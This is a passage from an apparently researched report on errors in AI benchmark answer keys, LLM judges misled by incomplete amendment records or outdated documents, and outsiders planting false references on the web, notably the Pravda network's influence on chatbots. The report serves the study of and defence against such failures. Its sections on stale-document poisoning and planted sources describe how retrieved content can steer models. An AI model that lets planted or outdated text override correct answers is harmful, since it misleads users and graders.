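One of the largest gains in this audit was on the physics part of HLE, where GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% as the number of questions fell from 202 to 116. That works out to about 96 correct answers before the audit and 91 after it, so the whole rise came from the smaller question set. Removing faulty questions is reasonable, but the experts reviewed only questions on which the grader had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol, so they could not find wrong keys that the model had matched.

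The result on CMT-Benchmark, a set of condensed matter theory problems, is stronger evidence. The experts kept 49 of the 50 questions and repaired 29 of them. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% under the same judge before and after the repairs. Some repairs added assumptions missing from the original questions, so the model also had more information.

### Using disagreement to find errors

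Experts can't recheck every benchmark in full, so researchers use models to decide which items to review first. An answer key is suspect when weak models often give the key's answer and strong models usually give a different one. A question that every model gets wrong may just be hard.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, turned this idea into a statistical test. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it estimates the ability of the people taking a test and the properties of its questions together. Land and Bikel applied it to 114 models and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Some of these benchmarks have factual multiple-choice questions, while others ask which of several responses is best. The probability that a model agrees with the key on an item is

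P = c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve. A very weak model's answer matches the key with probability c, and a very strong model's answer matches it with probability d.

For a sound item, d should be close to 1, even if the question is hard. Land and Bikel therefore fitted each item twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0, where agreement with the key falls as ability rises. They compared how well the two curves explained the models' answers:

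Δ = fit with d = 0 − fit with d = 1

The fit is the average log-likelihood, which measures how probable the curve makes the observed answers. The test flags an item when Δ is positive, and it flagged 874 of the 19,164 items left after filtering. Of these, 81% had a wrong label or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. Among the 200 items with the highest Δ, 95% had a wrong label, excluding subjective cases. A much simpler method, which ranks items by how many of the ten strongest models reject the key, reached 91.5%.

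Many errors came from how the benchmarks' developers made the labels. Some used automatic rules that rewarded a response for meeting a surface requirement even when another response answered the question better. Others copied mistakes from older datasets. In one flagged item, the response labelled as better falsely states that women are expected to lead business meetings in Japan.

These percentages depend on the judgement of another model, GPT-5.4, which decided whether each label was wrong after reading arguments from models on both sides. If GPT-5.4 makes the same mistake as the strong models that rejected the key, it will call a correct label wrong. Taking GPT-5.4 out of the 114 models barely changed the ranking of suspicious items, but that does not rule out mistakes shared by many models.

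The test also flagged six of 165 questions from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science set. Land and Bikel treated these as false alarms because two independent experts had to answer each question correctly before it entered the set. They suggest that weak models answered almost at random while stronger ones chose the same attractive wrong option, which produces the same pattern as a wrong key.

False alarms were far more common in an audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks by Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*. They flagged 1,140 questions on which most models disagreed with the key, and an automated checker with search access examined 998 of them. It found that the key was wrong in 23.8% of those and correct in 65.4%, with the rest in neither group. The 23.8% covers only these flagged questions, so it is not the error rate of the benchmarks.

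Several differences could explain why so many more flags were correct in the audit by Land and Bikel. They used 114 models and accounted for each model's ability, while Berriche and colleagues relied on a majority among ten. Cybersecurity questions draw on databases that change over time, so models may share the same gap in knowledge. To confirm errors, one audit had a model weigh arguments and the other searched for evidence.

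Looking for disagreements between models and the key won't reveal an error that the models share. They may have learned the key writer's misconception, or an answer that was right when both the key and their training data were written but is now outdated. Reviewing some questions where the models' answers match the key can help. *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, rechecked the 20 multiple-choice items that the fewest models got right and the 20 that all 21 models got right. It removed two and sent 19 back for revision, although some of these may have had unclear wording rather than a wrong key.

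Models' answers can also help catch mistakes before a benchmark is released. The contributors to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) often revised their questions, and sometimes their answers, after reading models' replies. They also re-reviewed questions that no model had solved. With this approach, however, a wrong key gets less attention if a model happens to match it.

Land and Bikel found a real system that resembles system B in the table. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B is a reward model, which scores responses to help developers train other models. On preference items that the test had flagged as mislabelled, it agreed with the key 78% of the time, compared with 38% for other reward models. Its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to them. Land and Bikel could not tell which because the data are not public, and they treat the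 result as a reason to investigate rather than proof of contamination.

### Checking a key against its rules

When an answer should follow from a written policy and the facts of a case, an auditor can check the key by working through the policy step by step, without relying on models' answers. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, audited nine benchmarks of this kind. They traced answers to their sources, ran the programs that produced the answers, and tested the graders on constructed examples.

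RuleArena Tax asks for the tax or refund due in a given case. The program that produced its answer key left out an instruction on one line of the tax form, which tells the taxpayer to enter zero if a subtraction gives a negative result. In one case the program kept −1,090 instead, so the key showed a refund of $387 when the taxpayer owed $703. Adding the missing instruction changed 27 of the 300 answers in the key.

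Xiao and Cai then regraded the same model responses with the corrected key, so any change in the scores came from the key. The number of accepted answers rose from 209 to 224 for Haiku 5.5, from 241 to 261 for GPT6 Luna, and from 195 to 220 for Gemma 4 31B. Haiku's lead over Gemma shrank from 14 answers to four. One of Haiku's answers lost credit because other mistakes in its calculation had produced the old key's wrong amount.

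Rerunning the program that produced an answer key is not enough to verify the key, since a faulty program will repeat its error. In OpenExempt, a benchmark about which assets a debtor can protect from creditors, rerunning the code reproduced intermediate values that conflicted with the final answers. Comparing only the totals can also miss errors that cancel out. One program in DeonticBench counted a dependent twice and left out the taxpayer, but still reached the correct total exemption of $4,000.

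The same benchmark can also contain conflicting answers to identical questions. In the strict test set of PolicyGuardBench, Xiao and Cai found 60 groups of records with the same visible input but different labels. A system that always gives the same answer to the same input must disagree with at least 61 of the 11,545 test labels. These conflicts don't show which labels are wrong, and the records may have lost details that would have distinguished them.

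As in the physics audit, the grader sometimes caused more scoring errors than the key. The grader for a tax task in LegalBench deleted decimal points, so it read $259,487.13 as 25,948,713. It also rejected every correct answer of zero. Fixing both faults raised the number of accepted answers from 8 or 9 out of 96 to between 87 and 91, with the key unchanged.

### Whether a good key matters more than a strong judge

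An operator with limited resources may have to choose between a stronger judge and a more careful answer key. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) compared the two. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with full reference answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older benchmark. Human annotators then graded 1,200 responses from six models. Five of those models also judged the responses, with either no reference answer, one they had written themselves, or one written by a person.

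The table shows agreement with the human grades when the judge marked one response at a time. The measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge and its own answer to the question | No reference | Judge's own answer | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, correct | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o, incorrect | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
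| Qwen-2.5-7B, correct | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, incorrect | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, GPT-4o was poor at judging responses to questions it could not answer itself. A human reference raised its agreement on those questions from 0.16 to 0.81. Krumdick and colleagues also found that a small judge such as Qwen-2.5-7B could do better with a human reference than GPT-4o could without one. The two judges' scores cover different questions, because each judge failed to answer a different set, but the comparison held when both graded the same responses.

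References helped mainly because they were correct. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, average agreement across the five judges was 0.69 with human references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's own answers, verified by people. It was 0.46 with no reference and 0.50 with a reference from an unrelated question. When people edited the right reference to make its final answer wrong, agreement fell to 0.21, lower than with an unrelated reference or none. The judges mostly rejected correct responses, although a few noticed the error and overruled the reference.

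Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the reference answers GPT-4 had written for the 40 MT-Bench questions were wrong or had invalid reasoning. They advise having people check references even when a model writes them. The experiment compared entirely correct references with entirely wrong ones, so it does not show that a key with a few mistakes is worse than no key.

Later work also suggests that references help, though it used different tests. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), also on financial tasks, giving the judge a grading rubric raised its correlation with expert grades from 0.204 to 0.627. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports that references raised average agreement among 11 open-weight judges from 76.6% to 81.4%. A vote among five references was only slightly more accurate than the best single reference, at 82.3% compared with 81.4%. Agreement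 among judges is weaker evidence than agreement with experts, because a shared wrong reference could also make judges agree more.

Neither of these later results comes from a test with a wrong reference. The closest repetition of that part of the experiment is the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues, in which newer judges also did worse when given a false solution than when given none.

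## References that have gone out of date

An answer key that passed a careful audit when it was new may contain errors two years later because the facts have changed. A judge whose own knowledge is just as old won't detect them. Some judges ignore a reference answer that has been swapped for an absurd one, but an answer that used to be right rarely looks absurd.

### How fast answer keys age

Jiang and colleagues, who found the outdated population answer in SelfAware, measured ageing in that set and four others. A language model first picked out the time-sensitive questions, whose answers can change. A search program then looked for the current answer to each one, starting with Wikipedia, and the researchers compared the results with the keys as of 19 July 2025. Two of their measures are shares of the time-sensitive questions:

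drift score = share where the key differs from the current answer

misleading rate = share where a model gives the current answer and the key has a different one

The table gives both as percentages, with the lowest and highest misleading rates among eight models released in 2023 and 2024.

| Question set | Released | Drift score | Misleading rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 37.1 | 9.2 to 19.9 |
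| BoolQ | May 2019 | 63.8 | 7.6 to 17.1 |
| Natural Questions | July 2019 | 24.2 | 9.5 to 24.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 36.9 | 8.1 to 23.1 |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 28.3 | 10.5 to 22.5 |

Both measures cover only time-sensitive questions, so the effect on a whole benchmark is smaller. If a fifth of a benchmark's questions were time-sensitive, a misleading rate of 24% would lower the total score by about five points. Age alone doesn't explain the differences between the sets, since BoolQ and Natural Questions came out two months apart but have the highest and lowest drift scores.

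The search program also made mistakes. Annotators reviewed 105 of its answers and found that 89.52% accurately reflected the evidence behind them. If all the other answers conflicted with answer keys that were still correct, they would add about ten points to a drift score. That is a large part of the 24% for Natural Questions but a small part of the 64% for BoolQ. The annotators also compared each answer only with the pages the program had found, so they could have failed to notice that a page was out of date.

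The highest misleading rate, 24.1% for GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, needs particular caution because it may partly result from using the same model to extract the current answers from the search results. The rate almost equals the drift score, which would mean that GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer to nearly every question with an outdated key, a year after its release.

The misleading rate counts only false rejections, but an old key also causes false acceptances. To measure the net effect of both errors, Jiang and colleagues subtracted each model's score against the key from its accuracy against current facts. The result was positive in 70% of their comparisons, so the old keys usually made models look worse than they were. The opposite can also happen. BoolQ's questions come with passages as old as the key. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy was 2.7 points above its score without the passages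 but 12.2 points below it with them, because the model had moved towards the outdated answers that the key marks as correct.

Maintainers could decide when to recheck a reference answer by estimating how long it will stay correct. *How often do Answers Change?* (2026) proposes classifying questions by how often their answers change and by whether that rate is steady or depends on circumstances. An answer naming the latest winner of an annual prize needs checking every year. The name of a country's prime minister may stay correct for a decade and then change twice in a few months.

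It can be hard to tell whether a wrong answer is outdated. In *GT-FENG*, Feng (2026) describes a model that put Oklahoma's income limit for parents on Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people on low incomes, at 41% of the federal poverty level. The figure was wrong for the date in question, but it matched both Oklahoma's 2018 limit and Iowa's current one. Feng also sorted wrong answers about French tax law by which documented rules they matched. With few past rules on file, 3.1% of the errors matched only rules from another date. This rose to 32.6% when Feng added the other versions of each law, then fell to 21.4% when Feng added the remaining figures from the applicable version, because some of the same answers matched those too. The number of errors counted as "outdated" therefore depends on how many past rules the evaluator has on file.

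### Old evidence in fact-checking sets

Fact-checking benchmarks often store the evidence for each claim along with its label, and both can go out of date. In *CAAFC*, Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026) searched for newer evidence on the claims in three such benchmarks. They flagged a claim when three models that had read the new evidence all gave the same verdict and contradicted the label. After examining these conflicts, they concluded that the stored evidence was outdated or lacked context for 57 of 500 claims in AVeriTeC, 73 of 733 in CoverBench and 245 of 5,000 in FACTors. Three people reviewed 100 of the flagged claims and largely agreed that the new evidence was better.

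One of their examples shows how newer evidence can mislead. AVeriTeC labelled as true a claim that the U.S. Surgeon General had previously said masks were not effective in protecting the public from coronavirus. The newer evidence, from 2021, described how the Surgeon General had discouraged the public from buying masks in early 2020 and how officials later reversed this advice. All three models then judged the claim false. But the claim is about what the Surgeon General had said earlier, so the later change of advice does not make it untrue.

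Removing the flagged claims raised the accuracy of the researchers' own fact-checker on AVeriTeC from 78% to 88%. The fact-checker had 390 correct verdicts out of 500 before the removal, and the same 390 out of the remaining 443 would give 88%, so the increase does not show that it had been right about the flagged claims.

### What one old document can do

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) measured how often one outdated document changes a model's correct answer to a question. The models did not grade other systems' output, so the results show how strongly old text can influence a model but do not measure errors in verdicts.

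The researchers collected 317 cases in which official guidance had changed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. They first asked the model a question about each case without a document and kept the questions it answered correctly. Then they asked those questions again with a short piece of evidence, from a dated official source, that supported the old answer.

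GPT-5.5 changed 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. It changed its answers much less often in law (12 of 46), software (2 of 18) and platform policy (2 of 15), though these samples are small. Four open-weight models also changed their answers most often in medicine, at rates between 66% and 91%.

The instructions made a large difference. In the main version of the test, the researchers described the evidence as "most current" and told the model to follow it if it conflicted with prior knowledge. When they gave Qwen2.5-7B the same medical evidence with a neutral heading and no such order, 37% of its correct answers became wrong. Adding the order raised this to 75%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 30% and 66%. Operators often give judges a similar order to make them follow the reference, which may also make the judges more likely to follow an outdated one.

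Telling models to distrust documents would also have a drawback. With a current document, the open-weight models correctly answered between 97% and 100% of the medical questions they had got wrong without it.

A model may follow a document even if it can recognise that the document is outdated. In a separate prompt, Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated medical recommendations as superseded, but it also gave that label to 39 of the 87 current ones. When told to follow the outdated recommendations, it still got wrong 35 of the 53 questions it had answered correctly without them.

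### A judge with an incomplete record

Many organisations keep an amendment record, which lists the documents that newer ones have replaced. A judge with this record can check whether a source is still in force, but the records often have gaps. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested what happens when a replacement is missing from the record but the judge can see both documents.

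The researchers used Requests for Comments (RFCs), the numbered documents in which the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes internet standards. The publisher's index lists which RFC replaced which, so they did not need people to label the answers. They chose 48 cases in which one new RFC replaced one old one. Each question asked which document specified a given subject on a given date, and each answer cited one RFC. The table shows the four kinds of answer.

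| Answer | Document it cites | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | An old RFC, for a date after its replacement | Flag as replaced |
| Control | The new RFC, for the same date | Pass |
| Date control | The old RFC, for a date before the new one existed | Pass |
| Decoy | An old RFC that a newer one updated but did not replace | Pass |

A judge that flags every old document will catch the faults but fail the date controls. In a pilot, Qwen2.5-32B caught 42 of the 48 faults, about as many as the strongest judges, but it also flagged 43 of the 48 date controls. The decoys test for a different shortcut, in which a judge flags a problem whenever it is given a newer document on the same subject.

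The judges saw the title, date and abstract of both documents. The researchers removed any sentence in an abstract that named the other document or mentioned the replacement, so the judges usually had to infer that one document had replaced the other. In one pair, RFC 6342 came out a month after RFC 6312, with the same title and abstract. In most versions of the test, the judges also saw one line from the amendment record about the cited document. A fault counted as caught only if the judge gave replacement as the reason.

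With a correct record, each of the four judges caught at least 47 of the 48 faults. A simple program that looks up the document in the record would have caught all 48, so we learn little about the judges from this result. The record also reduced false alarms on decoys from eight to none for GPT-5.5 and from nine to four for Claude Opus 4.5.

Shah and colleagues then removed half of the replacements from the record, so the line for these documents wrongly gave the old RFC's status as "in force". The table shows how many of the 24 affected faults each judge caught, first from the texts alone and then with the incomplete record in four forms.

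| Judge | Texts alone | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | Labelled unverified | Warning of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

With the "in force" line, every judge missed faults it had caught from the texts alone, and none caught a fault it had missed before. In 75 of the 77 misses, the judge passed the answer without raising any problem, so an operator would have seen an ordinary approval.

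The researchers repeated this comparison with a second random selection of 24 missing replacements, half of which were also in the first. Gemini's catches fell from 22 to 4, GPT-5.5's from 24 to 10, Claude's from 19 to 12 and Gemma's from 17 to 0. The drop therefore probably doesn't come from an unlucky selection. The differences between judges are less certain, because Claude kept 10 of its 11 catches in the pilot, which removed a different set of replacements.

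### How complete the record must be

Over all 48 faults, the half-empty record was worse than no record for every judge. GPT-5.5 caught 33 with it and 46 without it, and Gemini caught 25 and 43. A more complete record could still help. Let g be the share of replacements missing from the record. Let k be the judge's catch rate when the record has the replacement, m its catch rate when the replacement is missing, and t its catch rate from the texts alone. The record helps the judge catch more faults if

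(1 − g)k + gm > t

Based on the counts from the first selection, the record helps GPT-5.5 only if fewer than about 7% of replacements are missing from it. The limit is about 11% for Gemini, 33% for Gemma and 37% for Claude. These estimates are rough because m comes from only 24 faults per judge and might change if gaps were rarer. They also leave out the false alarms that a record prevents. But they show why a record can harm a capable judge. GPT-5.5 caught nearly every fault by reading the texts, so the record could help only a little, and even a few gaps outweighed that benefit.

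Shah and colleagues removed replacements at random, but real gaps probably cluster among recent changes or in the work of particular publishers. The overall share of missing entries could therefore look acceptable even though the record is unreliable for the documents people ask about most.

### Why a true statement misled the judges

Changing "in force" to "no replacement recorded" made the line true, but no judge came close to the number of faults it had caught from the texts alone. A missing entry is evidence that a document is still current only if somebody would have recorded its replacement. Suppose that the record never lists a false replacement. A document that is still in force then never has an entry, and a replaced document lacks one with probability g, so

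odds of replacement given no entry = odds from the texts × g

Suppose that, based on the texts, the odds of a replacement are 9 to 1, but the record doesn't list one. If the record lacks half of all replacements, the odds are still 4.5 to 1, and the judge should flag the answer. If it lacks only 1%, the odds fall to 0.09 to 1, or about one chance in twelve, and the judge should pass the answer.

The prompt included no information about how complete the record was. It introduced the line as an "amendment record lookup", which sounds official, and a judge that treated the record as nearly complete would have been right to rely on it. This also explains why the new wording made so little difference, since "no replacement recorded" and "in force" mean the same thing in a complete record.

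Shah and colleagues consider reliance on the record one of three possible explanations. The line is also short, explicit and close to the end of the prompt, so it may influence a verdict more than a replacement that the judge must infer from two abstracts. Or the judge may treat the line as part of the question instead of as evidence. Labelling the line unverified restored most of the catches for three judges, even though the line was still just as short and prominent, which counts against prominence as the main cause. The experiment can't show how the models reached their verdicts.

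The judges' success with the texts alone may also be hard to repeat elsewhere. In 33 of the 48 pairs, the old and new RFCs had nearly identical titles, and each judge caught between 29 and 33 of those faults. In the 15 pairs where the titles differed, GPT-5.5 caught 13, Gemini 11, Claude 7 and Gemma 2. All the decoys they wrongly flagged also had nearly identical titles. The judges seem to treat similarity as a sign that one text replaces the other. This works well for RFCs because a new one often repeats much of the old abstract, but an amendment to a contract may look nothing like the original.

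### Labels and warnings

An operator who knows that a record has gaps can tell the judge. Shah and colleagues tried labelling the line as an unverified note from an automated tagger and, separately, warning the judge that the record omitted some replacements. With either change, GPT-5.5 and Claude caught at least as many faults as they had from the texts alone. Gemini recovered most of its catches with the label and nearly all with the warning, while Gemma recovered few with either. The improvements were statistically significant for GPT-5.5 and Gemini. Claude had lost only eight catches, too few for its recovery to be significant.

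The warning also brought back the false alarms. With the "in force" line, GPT-5.5 and Gemini had flagged none of the 48 decoys. With the warning added, GPT-5.5 flagged eight and Gemini six, the same numbers as with the texts alone. Shah and colleagues conclude that the judges had mostly switched from one source to the other without weighing them case by case, since the record was correct about every decoy. But a judge can't tell from the record when it is correct, because a decoy and a fault with a missing replacement carry the same "in force" line. Even a judge that weighed the evidence well would therefore have to flag more decoys once it was told that the record had gaps.

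Alternatively, a program could check the incomplete record so that the judge never sees it. The program would look up each cited document, flag those with a recorded replacement, and send the rest to the judge with the texts alone. Shah and colleagues did not test this, but their counts imply that it would catch 47 of the 48 faults with GPT-5.5 or Gemini, 41 with Claude and 37 with Gemma. The first three judges caught nearly the same number with the warning, and Gemma caught eight fewer. Each judge would raise between six and nine false alarms on decoys, the same number as with the texts alone.

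Warnings do not work on every task. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) showed judges a low score, supposedly from an earlier evaluation of the same answer. In a test on one summary, this lowered GPT-4.1's average score by 0.43 on a five-point scale. Telling it to disregard the earlier score did not help, as the drop was then 0.46. The same instruction did help when GPT-4.1 classified 219 messaging campaigns by whether they complied with the rules. A wrong earlier label reduced its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%, but with the instruction its accuracy was 74.4% whether or not it saw the label. The warning about missing replacements, unlike this instruction, described a specific fault in the record, and the judge had the documents to consult instead. An operator should test any warning on the intended judge and task, and count false alarms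 as well as catches.

### Reporting a conflict

A judge that can only pass an answer or name a fixed type of error may be unable to report that its sources disagree. After seeing the main results, Shah and colleagues gave the judges one more reason for flagging an answer: the record conflicts with the texts, or the judge cannot confirm that the document is current.

Gemini used the option to report a conflict for 14 of the 24 faults with missing replacements, so it could probably detect a conflict in many of the answers it had previously approved without comment. Gemma used it for three and GPT-5.5 for two. Claude never used it, but correctly identified 13 replacements in this version of the test, compared with nine before. The judges almost never reported a conflict on a correct answer. Gemini and Gemma each did so once, on a decoy.

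For Gemini, this would give an operator a short list for human review with few unnecessary entries. It would not fix the verdicts automatically, because Gemini still identified none of the 24 replacements as replacements. The researchers tried only one wording on one selection of missing replacements, so the other judges might respond better to a different prompt.

### Dates and periods of validity

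Adding a publication date to a document is an obvious remedy, but a date does not show when the document stopped applying. Ahmed and colleagues tested this difference with 50 changes whose timing they could confirm from official sources. They gave a model the same old evidence twice and changed only the date of the question, so that the evidence was valid the first time and outdated the second. They then calculated

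gap = rate of old answers while valid − rate of old answers once outdated

A model that always uses the evidence correctly has a gap of 100 points. The table shows the gap when the prompt gave only the dates, and when it also included a sentence or a small table stating when the evidence stopped applying.

| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
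| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

The larger models followed an explicit end date almost perfectly, but they rarely changed their answers when they saw only the dates. With an end date, the model has little to do except compare two dates, because somebody else has already done the harder work of finding out when the evidence expired. If the record is incomplete and nobody has entered a replacement, the old document has no end date and looks as if it still applies.

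Some systems instead try to keep old documents from reaching the model by ranking recent ones higher. Ahmed and colleagues tested a search step with one current and two outdated documents for each question. It scored each document as

score = 0.5 × similarity to the question + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the text mentions replacing older guidance

When the search step used a recency score and the documents had accurate dates, the share of correct answers that became wrong fell by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o on questions about law and medicine, but 53% to 61% still became wrong. One possible reason is that the recency score covered the full range of years in the collection, so two documents a few years apart could have similar scores. Without dates, results ranged from 4.0 points better to 1.1 points worse. With incorrect dates, the search step never chose the current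 document.

Even with accurate dates, the newest document is sometimes the wrong one. France's standard corporate tax rate is now 25%, but the correct answer to a question about 2018 is 33⅓%. *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (Cymbler, Guez and Fabre, 2026) tested eleven models on 209 questions about figures in French tax law that had since changed. When the models received the current version of the right article, they answered 2.7% correctly on average, mostly because the test used questions whose answers no longer appeared in that version. When a search step could choose among past versions by their dates of validity, the average rose to 98.3%. The French government publishes start and end dates for each version, but many other collections lack them.

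Ordinary web search may also favour current law. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) compared models' answers to questions about the law before and after late October 2014. Models using web search scored 0.20 to 0.24 higher on the later period, but the difference was not significant when they answered from memory or from a selected collection of statutes.

Cymbler and colleagues graded the answers with a program that looked for the right article number and amount. They argue that a language-model judge might accept a figure from the wrong year because it matches what the judge learned in training. They did not test this, and the judge used by Prior and colleagues did better than the argument suggests. Its scores on 192 answers had a correlation of 0.853 with a legal expert's, though the two agreed less closely on answers that models wrote from memory or after a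 web search.

An answer key can also keep the old answer and label it as outdated. Ahmed and colleagues gave their judge, GPT-4o, both the current and the superseded answer to each question and asked it to classify responses as current, superseded or unclear. It matched the final human labels on 185 of 200 responses. With such a key, a developer can tell whether a system gave an outdated answer or made some other mistake.

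Stored verdicts also need maintenance. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) examined 18,543 automated verdicts on published descriptions of tools that AI systems can use. Of these, 747 (4%) applied to a description that the publisher had changed or withdrawn. About half were out of date from the start because the judge had read an old copy, and the rest became outdated later. Only 13 had passed their expiry date, so a time limit would have missed almost all of them. A system can catch these cases by storing a digital fingerprint of the text with each verdict and checking it against the current online version. The same check would detect a changed operator policy, but not an outdated answer key, because the key's text stays the same.

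## References planted by an outsider

Many checkers fetch their references from the open web, where anyone can publish. An outsider can therefore plant a false reference there, even though they usually can't change the judge, its instructions or a stored answer key.

A planted text can change a verdict only if a search engine indexes it, the checker retrieves it for the right claim, and the judge gives it enough weight against the other evidence. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, a survey by Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), describes research showing that planted documents can mislead fact-checkers built on web retrieval.

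Much of the evidence on real cases concerns the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian websites that pose as news outlets. Studies of the network tested chatbots that answer questions, not judges that grade answers. Both can rely on the same kind of web search, so the studies still help show how often the network's texts reach a model and what the model does with them.

### Publication and indexing

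Publishing is the easiest step in planting a reference and the hardest to stop. *Claude’s Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026), an audit for the misinformation-tracking company NewsGuard, reports that the Pravda network has nearly 300 active sites and published 6.3 million articles in 2025, repeating 115 false claims. An earlier count, in The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, was 150 domains and about 3.6 million articles.

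DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) describes links to the network among Wikipedia's sources and in Community Notes, which X users write to add context to posts. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, so an editor who spots such a link can delete it. Until someone does, a checker that trusts Wikipedia may treat a claim that cites the link as well sourced.

A search engine can leave a known propaganda site out of its results or rank it low. But Marc Faddoul, who directs the nonprofit AI Forensics, told Marchl and colleagues that articles warning about the Pravda network may have raised its sites' rankings by linking to them, because search engines treat links as a sign of importance. This is hard to test because chatbot companies reveal little about how their systems choose sources. The same pages can also reach a model through its training data. DFRLab's *Pravda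 in the pipeline* (2026) reports Pravda content in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use to train models.

### Why a checker retrieves a planted text

A search step passes only a few documents to the checker, so a planted text has to rank above genuine ones on the same subject. This is difficult for a widely reported event and much easier for a data void, a subject with little reliable coverage.

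NewsGuard and academic researchers disagree about how much the Pravda network has achieved. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33.5% of their answers, debunked them in 48.2% and were inconclusive in 18.2%, according to The Decoder. NewsGuard suggested that the network was "grooming" language models by flooding the web with falsehoods for them to absorb.

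Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much lower rates. Working from two countries, they gave four chatbots 13 prompts about false claims and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported the claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Three of the prompts covered claims that reputable media had widely debunked. The other ten were narrow. Five came from NewsGuard's audit, and five were written to match very specific Pravda stories. All 34 answers that cited Pravda were responses to these ten prompts.

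Alyukov and colleagues conclude that data voids explain the citations better than grooming does. But the two explanations overlap, because a propaganda campaign can produce the false article that a chatbot retrieves when reliable coverage is missing. If the campaign invents an event, there is no honest coverage of it at first. The dispute matters more for the remedy, since reliable reporting can fill a gap in coverage, but a deliberate campaign can then move on to a new claim.

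The results also show that citations are a poor measure of influence. Only four of the 21 false answers used a Pravda link as support, so the other 17 must have had some other basis. Microsoft's Copilot produced almost all the Pravda citations, but Google's Gemini supported false claims most often, in 13.5% of its answers.

Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for withholding its full set of prompts, for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for mixing claims the chatbot repeated with claims it flagged as false. The breakdown in The Decoder does separate those two groups, but without the prompts and coding rules, outsiders can't check how NewsGuard classified each answer.

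### The latest figures

NewsGuard's later work suggests that web search is part of the problem. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading AI tools repeated false claims about the news in response to 35% of prompts in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. As the tools adopted web search, the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, and the share of their answers that repeated false claims rose from about 26% to 35%.

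In April 2026 Marchl and colleagues found that Claude repeated pro-Kremlin falsehoods in three of 20 answers to ordinary users' questions. One falsehood was that the French magazine *Le Point* had reported that 20,000 Ukrainian soldiers deserted after medical treatment in France. Claude cited a Pravda site and apparently didn't check the magazine's own website. With only 20 answers, the result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 38%, so it doesn't establish the sharp rise that NewsGuard describes from earlier audits, in which Claude cited Russian state-affiliated sources only 4% of the time.

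The think tank Demos studied how five AI models handled claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that about one in six of the 3,000 answers supported or amplified the claims. Another 31% used them without mentioning their source, and 52% rebutted them.

GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tests Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover. The headline figure of about 70% covers all answers that repeated the claim, including those that attributed it to Russia and warned that it was unconfirmed. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral in 48%, which is about 20% and 34% of all their answers.

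The largest study, Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), suggests the opposite. Greene and Shapiro put 6,000 questions, generated from Kremlin propaganda and from news about Ukraine, to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. When the question was about a Kremlin narrative, fewer than 10% of answers matched Kremlin narratives, and the rate was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine.

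| Audit | Subject of the questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | False claims from the Pravda network | 33.5% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | Pravda claims, mostly narrow ones | 5% supported the claim |
| Marchl and colleagues, 2026 | Ten pro-Kremlin falsehoods, Claude only | 15% repeated the claim |
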